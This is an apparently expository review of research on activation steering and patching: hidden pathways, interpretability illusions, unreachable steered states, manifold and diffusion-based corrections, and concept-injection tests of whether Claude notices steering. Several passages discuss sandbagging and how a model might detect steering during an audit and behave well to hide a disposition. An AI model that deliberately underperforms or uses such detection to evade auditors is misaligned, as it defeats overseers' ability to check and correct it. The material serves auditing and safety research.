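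In case 2, however, the sum inside u₃ is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. The three units take the values (0.25, 0, 0), the same as for the first natural class-A activation. The steered activation is off-distribution, but the next layer's output matches a natural one, so no later layer could detect the difference. A transformer's residual stream would still carry the off-distribution activation forward, but this network doesn't have a residual stream.

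Grant and colleagues also moved the steered activations to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations. The switch to class A then disappeared, which they take as confirmation that divergence had caused it. But in both cases the nearest point is the class-A average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network doesn't classify even that average as class A. The correction also undoes the switch in case 2, where only an ordinary unit fired, so in this example it doesn't distinguish a hidden pathway from a normal one.

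### Dormant changes

An intervention can also look harmless in the contexts that a researcher tests and change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. To illustrate it, they add a class C to the same network, along with a number c that depends on the context. The scores are now

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. For the steered activation in case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both get 0.25 and C gets c − 0.5. As long as c is below 0.75, the network answers A, as the researcher intended. Once c rises above 0.75, it answers C.

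Without steering, u₃ is zero and class C scores c − 1, so it beats B's 0.25 only when c exceeds 1.25. The paper gives this natural threshold as 1, but at c = 1 class C scores 0 and still loses. So for any c between 0.75 and 1.25, steering produces a class-C answer that no natural activation would give. This range is twice as wide as the paper's. A researcher who tested the steering vector only in contexts with low values of c would miss this.

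The paper includes a rough procedure for finding harmful divergence. The researcher fits a flat surface through the natural activations closest to the altered one and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies outside that surface. The researcher then adds that part to many other natural activations and checks whether the output ever changes. Grant and colleagues warn that this can miss dormant changes, because nobody can test every context. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions diverge and repeat them in varied contexts. For an auditor, good behaviour under steering on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour on another, even if the model does not detect the steering.

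### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had argued about this kind of pathway two years earlier. Makelov and colleagues described a network that takes in a number x, computes the activation h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The first number in the activation varies but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs this network on 1 and patches in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃, which the network actually uses, would also give 5. The researcher might conclude that the network stores x in the patched direction, but the patch changed the output because the difference in h₁ between the two runs made h₂ nonzero. Makelov and colleagues call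 this an *interpretability illusion*.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that attention in layers 7 and 8 writes the order of the names into the residual stream, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. They used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream and another in the MLP that would make the model act as if the names were in the opposite order. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference is gone, and how often the model chose the wrong name.

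| Patch in GPT-2 Small | Fall in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

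If the MLP stored the order of the names, patching the whole MLP activation should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction in it. Instead, patching the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the component that can't influence anything by itself also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also got an even stronger effect from a direction in the MLP after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch like this can't show where the model stores the information.

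In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. They argue that these effects are just facts about the geometry of activations, and that the test for illusions would reject even good explanations. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network. The part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching from 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

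But the remainder is only about 0.45 long, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction passes the rescaled test as well, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The toy network therefore can't settle whether the test is any good. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in this network, since rotating the three hidden numbers can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. In GPT-2, a rotation like that would have to mix numbers from different components.

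Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas their own work with DAS often reaches around 85%, so they would have concluded that the MLP direction had captured nothing. They also point out that a preference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But here the patch cut the log odds of the right name by 46.7%, which lowered the odds from about 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1. That is a large change for one direction in a component that normally does almost nothing.

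Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on facts, in which they made GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, place one landmark in another landmark's city. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may learn only to return the other prompt's answer, which would reveal little about how the model recalls facts. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, because its test sentences used new names, objects and sentence patterns.

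The two groups agree on most of the facts about GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got a success rate of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree more about whether patched activations count as natural. Wu and colleagues maintain in their reply that patching stays within the range of activations that inputs can produce. In the toy network, however, every natural activation has the form (x, 0, x), and the patched activation (3, 2, 1) does not. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural but harmless, because nothing later in the network uses h₁. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the later paper by Grant and colleagues, which defines movement along a normally constant direction such as h₂ as divergence.

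### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence with the *Counterfactual Latent loss*, an extra penalty in the training of DAS. Each patch is supposed to give the activation a particular combination of values for the variables in the hypothesized algorithm. The researcher collects natural activations that already have this combination and averages them into a target t. The penalty for a patched activation p is

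½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

where ‖p − t‖ is the distance between the two and cos(p, t) is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the earlier experiment with Boundless DAS, adding a small amount of this penalty reduced the EMD without reducing accuracy. Steering along the activation manifold has a similar aim but works differently.

In a second test, the researchers made artificial activations for ten classes, arranged in a two-by-five grid, and added 16 dimensions of noise. They trained DAS either for correct behaviour alone or with the penalty alone. This time, they applied the penalty only to the coordinates that carry the variables. Training with the penalty gave an EMD of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for training on behaviour. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%.

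The penalty also helped when the researchers learned a rotation on one group of classes and applied it to another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of EMD. The runs used three kinds of training, so divergence may not be the only reason accuracy differed.

Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the average distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In the three-unit network, the sum inside u₃ is exactly zero for both natural class-A activations, so lowering h₄ by 0.01 is enough to make the unit fire. The target may also be unnatural, even though it is an average of natural activations. In the same network, the average of the class-A activations scores zero, so a patch that matched it exactly would fail to produce class A.

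### What a network could do with a hidden pathway

A network could use a unit that fires only under intervention to detect changes to its activations. Suppose the score in the three-unit network were u₁ + u₂ − u₃ instead of u₁ + u₂ + u₃. All four natural activations would get the same scores as before, since u₃ is zero for each of them. But the steered activation in case 1 would now score −0.5 and stay in class B, so the steering would fail. In case 2, u₃ is still zero after steering, so the activation would still move to class A.

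Ordinary training does not favour the minus sign, because if a unit is zero on every training input, the weight that multiplies it has no effect on the network's errors. The weight's sign is then set by chance at initialization, unless something else in training favours one sign. Grant and colleagues built their example by hand to show how a patch can mislead a researcher. In the language models, they measured how far interventions moved the activations, but they did not test whether any model detects the shift or changes its behaviour because of it.

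## Steered states that no prompt produces, and steering designed to look natural

Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions push activations from natural ones on average. Mishra and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether any prompt could have produced the steered activation, and proved that for almost every model none could. But a state that no prompt produces can still be so close to a natural one that the difference has no practical effect, so the proof doesn't show that a model could notice the steering.

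### Countable prompts in a continuous space

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the set of all prompts is *countable*, meaning they could be listed one after another, even with no limit on their length. Each prompt produces only one activation per token and layer, so the activations that prompts can produce are also countable. A countable set of points takes up none of the volume of a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues call everything outside this set of activations a hole.

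Suppose that an activation is a single number and that prompts can produce exactly the numbers with two decimals. Adding a random number such as 0.0518302 to 0.37 almost certainly gives a number that no prompt produces. But steering vectors usually come from the model's own activations, so they aren't random. If the steering vector is the difference between the activations 0.90 and 0.40, adding it to 0.37 gives 0.87, which some prompt produces. Most of the work in the proofs is ruling out such coincidences.

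### Three theorems

The proofs apply to models whose initial parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. They build on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. "Almost surely" means that the models for which this fails have a total probability of zero.

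For a steered prompt and an unsteered prompt, let g(Θ) be the squared distance between their activations in a model with parameters Θ. The activations match when g(Θ) = 0. The function g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1. One setting of the parameters that gives a positive distance, however unrealistic, is therefore enough to show that the pair matches only on a set without volume. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so if this holds for each pair, the parameters that produce any match at all also form a set without volume.

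The first theorem shows that if a steering vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that the steered activation equals the natural activation of any prompt, at any token, is zero.

The second theorem extends this to differences of means, provided that each of the two contrasting sets contains at least two prompts. It needs this condition because, with only prompt A in one set and prompt B in the other, the vector is the activation for A minus the activation for B. Steering B with strength 1 then gives exactly the activation for A at the token where the researcher collected the activations.

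The proof also assumes that the prompts do not all have the same length and that no position holds the same token throughout either set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet these conditions, but chat models put the same formatting markers at the start of every prompt, which violates the second condition. This is probably harmless, because markers that occur in both sets tend to cancel in the difference. A simpler argument also works for a fixed model and vector. Two prompts match only if their activations differ by exactly α times v, and at most one strength α satisfies this for each pair. Only countably many strengths can therefore produce a match, so a strength picked at random from an interval will miss them all. But researchers usually pick round numbers such as 1, and the theorem is still needed for those.

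The third theorem covers a vector chosen so that the steered activation at one token equals the natural activation of another prompt. Even then, the activations at the next token almost surely differ. The theorem assumes that the researcher adds the same vector at both tokens. If the researcher instead overwrites one layer's activations at every token with those from another prompt of the same length, the result is a perfectly natural state, because all later layers compute what they would for that prompt.

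All three results require the network's nonlinear functions to be smooth. GELU and tanh are smooth, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. The proofs also treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, which can make two different results equal. The theorems don't cover models that store their numbers very coarsely, so Mishra and colleagues tested one, a 4-bit version of Llama, and found that it behaved like the other models.

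### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion. They subtracted a vector associated with refusing requests and added one associated with an evil persona, using ten prompts for each vector.

The main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then repeats this for each later position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt takes at most a million comparisons instead of 10^50. SipIt recovered the original prompt from natural activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

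This tests a narrower claim than the theorems make. The researchers added the vector at every token, including the first, which has only as many possible natural activations as the vocabulary has tokens. Failing to find a match there shows that no prompt matches the steered activations at every position. It doesn't rule out a match between a later steered activation and a natural one somewhere in a longer prompt.

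The researchers then picked the closest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually reconstructed the original prompt exactly, and any errors were small, such as a wrong marker at the end. Higher steering strengths did not move the activations closer to other tokens. When the researchers ran the models on the reconstructed prompts, they got unsteered behaviour.

A steered activation therefore resembles the original text's activation with something added, rather than the activation of a different text. This helps the kind of detector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe, which needs to know the activation expected for the prompt. A program with a copy of the model could find that expected activation almost perfectly by reconstructing the prompt and running the model on it again. The steered model can't do this while it answers.

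SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They put 1 to 64 examples before the test question, each pairing a question with a steered model's answer. In Llama, the natural activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. Yet 32 to 64 examples were often enough to make the model behave as if steered. In Qwen, Gemma and the 4-bit Llama, the distance rose only slightly.

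These distances can't show whether the examples push the model in the direction of the steering vector. Suppose the natural activation is (0, 0), the steered one is (3, 0), and the examples move the natural one to (2, 4). The activation has moved two thirds of the way along the vector, but its distance from the steered one has grown from 3 to about 4.1 because it also moved sideways. Long prompts change activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour, so we would expect the distance to grow even if the examples and the vector worked partly through the same mechanism.

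The researchers also told Llama to copy a steered answer word for word. It did, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones. An automatic prompt optimizer didn't find a prompt that reproduced the steered activations either.

### Why the theorems do not settle detection

The theorem on random vectors also applies to a vector a billionth as long as the usual ones. Adding a vector that small would almost surely put the model in a state that no prompt produces, without changing a word of its answer. The theorems therefore don't show how far a steered state is from the nearest natural one, or whether the difference affects any later computation.

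In the SipIt experiments, even unsteered activations did not match exactly, because running a model on many inputs at once slightly changes its rounding errors. Mishra and colleagues counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next-best token's. If a model could detect any departure from the set of exactly reachable states, it would also have to detect the rounding changes caused by other inputs processed alongside its own.

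Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations come to natural ones to future work. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) addresses a small part of this question with an upper bound on the difference between an attention output under steering and under a prompt. The bound is zero in some cases and grows in proportion to the distance from them, up to a fixed cap. The bound applies only to one attention computation, and small differences can add up or cancel over dozens of layers.

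Successful steering is not evidence of a natural state either. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. They made three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sandbag, either by prompting them or by training them to show their ability only when given a password. They then searched for a single vector that would make the model rank the right answers first on 40 questions. On new questions, steering with these vectors raised average accuracy from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models.

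However, these vectors were almost at right angles to the difference of means between honest and sandbagging runs. The median absolute cosine was 0.05, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions in spaces of this size would typically give about 0.01. The steered models answered as honest models do, but their activations didn't move far in the direction that normally separates honest runs from sandbagging ones. This is not a serious problem for a test of ability, since a model can't get 85% of new questions right by accident, but it matters more if an auditor wants to know what a model is disposed to do when nobody steers it.

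### Stronger steering and worse output

Steering moves an activation by exactly the strength times the length of the vector. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides this by the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

If activations have an average length r of 50 and the vector has length 5, a strength of 2 gives η = 0.2. Expressing strength as η makes it comparable across layers and models.

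Raj steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, for a total of 56 combinations. For each one, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three standard benchmarks within a limit, then tested it on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 24 combinations had a useful strength that qualified, and only 9 of those still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of the 55 qualifying combinations passed both tests on new questions, and with a limit of 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

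Even these fairly cautious settings made the models worse at other tasks. With the 3-point limit, their perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly they predict it, rose by 6.63% on average. This increase was closely related to η (rank correlation 0.819). Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, but the test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

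*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) separates the intended effect of steering from the damage it does. It uses pairs of well-formed answers to the same question, one with the target attitude and one without. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures the model's preference, and their sum measures its utility, or ability to give a sensible answer. If steering changes the probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.09 and 0.01, the preference rises from 3:1 to 9:1, but the utility falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

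In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose roughly in a straight line at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving the manifold, and they model the log odds of utility as βD(α) + b, where

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the manifold, while L and p determine how quickly quality falls on either side. The formula explained at least 96% of the variation in utility in every setting. But it has eight adjustable numbers, because α₀, L and p take different values for positive and negative strengths, so it would fit many smooth curves with a single peak well, whatever caused the decline. Xu and colleagues did not measure the distance from the manifold directly, so their results show that quality falls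 with strength but not that leaving the manifold causes the fall.

### Steering along a curve

A large change to an activation can still end in a natural state if natural activations lie on a curve and the change follows it. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

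Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. Their aim resembles that of the Counterfactual Latent loss, but they choose a path through activation space instead of training a patch. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday and collected its activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged the ones that shared a correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

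For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line between the two averages. They then measured the distance from the model's probabilities for the possible answers to a similar curve through its natural output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). For example, if the model would naturally be certain of Tuesday but steering splits its probability evenly between Tuesday and Friday, the distance is about 0.35. The table shows the average distance from the natural curve along each kind of path.

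| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve reduced the distance by a factor of 2.8 on average. The probability moved from one day to the next in order, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes the same contrast in an experiment that steered a model towards a target probability distribution.

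Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve. The search used no information about where natural activations lie. The resulting paths explained between 47% and 78% of the shape of the activation curve, compared with 23% to 42% for straight lines. At least in these tasks, unnatural outputs do seem to come from leaving the region of natural activations, as Xu and colleagues assumed.

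The method needs to know in advance which answers exist and in what order they come. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed some of this requirement by learning the geometry from the model's output probabilities. Their paths made outputs more natural by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but did worse than existing methods on letters and ages. The weekday result comes from only 49 distinct questions. They caution that a smooth manifold may not strictly exist, and claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful.

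Neither group steered towards anything like honesty. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy as concepts still to test, and it isn't obvious what the ordered points on a curve for honesty would be.

### Moving steered activations back with a diffusion model

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a known order by learning what activations look like in general. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, they trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations that Llama models produced on web text. The model, called a *Generative Latent Prior* (GLP), learns to remove random noise that has been mixed with the activations.

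To correct a steered activation, the researchers add the steering vector as usual, then rescale the result, mix it with noise in equal parts and use GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides fine detail, which GLP fills in with values typical of natural activations, while most of the broad change from steering remains. More noise allows a more thorough correction but erases more of the steering.

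Luo and colleagues tested GLP by generating 50,000 activations from pure noise and comparing them with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets differ in their means and covariances. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. Luo and colleagues call the generated activations nearly indistinguishable from real ones, partly because the two sets overlap in a two-dimensional plot. But the distance is more than twice that between two real sets, so a detector that uses all 4,096 dimensions might well tell them apart. These figures are for activations generated from scratch, and steered activations after correction could be closer to natural ones or further away.

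The correction did improve the output. The researchers steered the same model with 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder and had another language model grade the results. At the same level of fluency, the correction made the text express the intended concept more strongly. The same was true for three personality traits. For example, text steered with an "evil" vector scored 34 out of 100 for fluency both at strength 2 without the correction and at strength 3 with it. In tests on a smaller Llama, the correction helped most when the vector was longer than the average activation, which is well beyond mild steering.

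Luo and colleagues suggest that GLP could also flag unusual activations, because it should make larger errors on them. An auditor could use this to check whether an intervention has made the activations too unusual before trusting the steered model's answers. However, GLP's ability to flag these activations would not show that the steered model can detect them too. GLP learned the distribution of activations from a billion examples, whereas language models are trained to predict text, which does not directly train them to recognize which of their own activations are unusual.

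### Whether models notice gentler steering

No published study appears to have tested whether language models can detect manifold steering or steering corrected with GLP. The nearest evidence, from *Can LLMs Introspect?*, concerns ordinary steering. In one experiment, a model had to say whether someone had altered its text, its "thoughts" or neither. The model could not reliably tell altered text from altered activations, so its apparent success at detecting steering may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. If so, steering that produces fewer irregularities should be harder to detect.

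But neither method removes the mismatch between the steered activation and the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks which day comes four days after Monday, and manifold steering replaces the activation for Friday with the average activation for Wednesday. The new activation is natural in itself, but it doesn't fit the question, which the model can still read through its attention to earlier tokens. GLP has the same limitation because it corrects each token's activation separately, without access to the text. Its output may be typical of web text in general but very unusual for the prompt.

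An experiment could separate the two explanations by steering towards the same concept with and without the correction, at strengths that change behaviour equally. If the correction lowered the detection rate without changing the false-positive rate, the model had probably been responding to unusual activations. If the detection rate stayed the same, a mismatch with the text would be the more likely cause. Auditors who only want fewer reports of steering could choose settings that produce fewer, but that wouldn't show how the model detects the steering.

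GLP is the more practical of the two methods for such an experiment. Tan and colleagues point out that a sandbagging model provides no honest activations to fit a manifold to, whereas GLP learns from ordinary web text. Luo and colleagues trained GLP on a base version of Llama, but it also worked on the version trained to follow instructions. An auditor with an honesty vector for that model could apply GLP's correction without first getting honest answers from it.

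## Asking Claude whether a concept was injected

The simplest way to find out whether a model notices ordinary steering is to ask it. Lindsey (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The two best models reported the steering and named the right concept in about 20% of trials, and they never reported steering when Lindsey left their activations alone. Critics have since argued that steering can produce such answers even if the model detects nothing.

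### How the experiment worked

In *concept injection*, the researcher steers a model with the vector of a known concept, then asks the model whether it notices anything. To make a vector for bread, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activation at the last token before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The main experiments used 50 such vectors, for words including dust, trumpets, secrecy and algorithms. Lindsey added each vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from, with a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8.

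The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Steering began just before this question and continued throughout the answer.

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. It also had to make that claim before or while naming the concept. This measure is stricter than the detection rate, because a model that reports an injection but names the wrong concept fails. The grading was lenient in one respect, though, because the grader's instructions accepted answers in which the model said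 it was "being drawn to the idea of" the concept, which doesn't clearly report an intervention.

In one example, Lindsey made the vector from a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. When steered with this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. Without steering, it wrote that it didn't detect an injected thought.

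It matters whether the model claims a detection before or after it mentions the concept, because a steered model tends to talk about the concept and can then infer from its own text that something is wrong. Lindsey reports a trial with the word "amphitheaters" in which the model first denied detecting anything, then used the word where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Anyone reading the text could have drawn the same conclusion. In the example with capital letters, the model claimed to notice a thought before its answer contained anything about shouting. The claim must therefore have come from its activations, although the vector could have made the model more likely to claim a detection without detecting any intervention.

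### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine publicly released Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the nine reported an injected thought in 100 trials without steering. With 50 trials, a rate of 20% means about ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many combinations of layer and strength also tends to inflate the figure a little.

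The most effective layer to steer was about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey steered later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, or reported one only after mentioning it. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. At lower strengths, the model usually denied detecting anything, and at higher ones the concept dominated the answer. For example, strong steering with "vegetables" made the model write that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

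Success also depended on the type of concept. Lindsey compared famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Opus 4.1 had some success with every type but did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. This may matter for audits, since honesty is also an abstract concept.

Random vectors were harder to detect. The model reported no injections until the vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors were detected about as often as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases the model named words with no apparent pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. But the model could still have been right that something had been injected.

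Lindsey also tested base models, which have learned only to predict text. They often reported injections that hadn't happened, and none had more correct identifications than false positives, so later training seems important for good performance. None of the Claude models had encountered concept injection in training, unlike the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to detect steering.

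An auditor would not normally tell a model to look for injected thoughts. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, steering raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers gave any sign that the model had recognized the concept in its own processing. The 20% detection rate measured with the explanation therefore probably overstates how often the model would notice steering in a real audit.

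Even a 20% chance of noticing steering would give a deceptive model little protection. In the earlier invented example, steering exposed 80% of models with a hidden disposition. If those models noticed the steering 20% of the time and then behaved well, steering would still expose 64% of them. The chance of a hidden disposition after a clean result would rise from 5% to about 8%. An audit with many questions would make hiding harder, because the model would have to notice the steering on every question that could expose it.

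### Making the model accept a planted word

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether Claude relies on its earlier activations when nobody has mentioned injected thoughts. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's answer for it, a technique called *prefilling*. The prefilled word, such as "bread", was unrelated to the sentence. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

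Lindsey repeated the conversation but added the bread vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the planted word. Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often, and in the published examples it made up a reason for choosing it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the vector matching the planted word had a larger effect than the vector of an unrelated word. Adding the matching vector only after the planted word, while the model processed the question about it, did not have a similar effect.

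Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model compares the word with what it had intended to say. But the vector may have changed what the model associated with the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural answer when the model processed the sentence again. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but that doesn't rule out a change in its associations.

The result also matters to auditors because it shows that one intervention can hide another. Steering made the model accept a change to the text that it would otherwise have rejected. This worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model and had no effect at the layer that worked best for injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that detecting injected thoughts and detecting changes to the text rely on different mechanisms.

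In a related test of whether models mistake injected concepts for text, Lindsey added a concept vector at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could also copy the sentence exactly. This task is easier than deciding whether someone has altered the text or the activations, which the models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* could not do reliably.

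### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey says that a model shows *introspective awareness* if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to do so in training fails this criterion.
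- *Internality*: the state does not influence the description by way of text that the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model internally represents the fact that it is in this state before or while it reports it. If steering pushes a model to write "love" and it therefore writes that it is thinking about love, that is not enough.

The injected-thoughts experiment tests accuracy by checking whether Claude names the right concept, grounding by comparing steered and unsteered trials, and internality by requiring Claude to report an injected thought before or as it names the concept. Lindsey didn't test metacognitive representation directly and calls this an important limitation.

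If Claude answers "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected, that is indirect evidence that it detected the injection. Naming the concept proves little, because steering with the bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely. But the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection, so to answer "yes", the model would seem to need an extra step in which it registers that bread doesn't belong in the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which also looks for the circuits behind detection, mentions this argument for treating the "yes" as better evidence than the name.

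Auditors have less reason to care whether a model detects steering from its internal states or from its output. A model that recognizes steering only because its own text is strange could still behave well for the rest of the audit, unless it has already revealed what it was hiding.

### Whether steering simply produces "yes"

The extra step would be unnecessary if steering made a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey put 20 unrelated questions to Opus 4.1 whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Steering with the same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often.

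Lindsey also considered whether the vector pushed the model to mention the concept, and the model said "yes" because that was the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18%, almost the same as before. This is good evidence against that explanation, but the 20 questions don't fully rule out a general push towards "yes".

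*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why. A language model gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. If the answer must be "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises Δ by 3.6 for every question. If Δ starts at −10 for a factual question, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.17%, and a researcher who counts answers will probably see no change. If Δ starts at −5 for the question about injected thoughts, the probability rises from 0.7% to 20%. The steering vector is still active at that point and helps the model name the right concept. A model that detects nothing could therefore produce results much like Lindsey's.

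The post applied this idea to 14 models with public weights, using 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. For each model, it compared the change in Δ for the question about injected thoughts with the change for factual questions. The difference averaged 0.013 across models, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but it ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. Positive and negative values cancelled out, so the average doesn't rule out that some models detected something.

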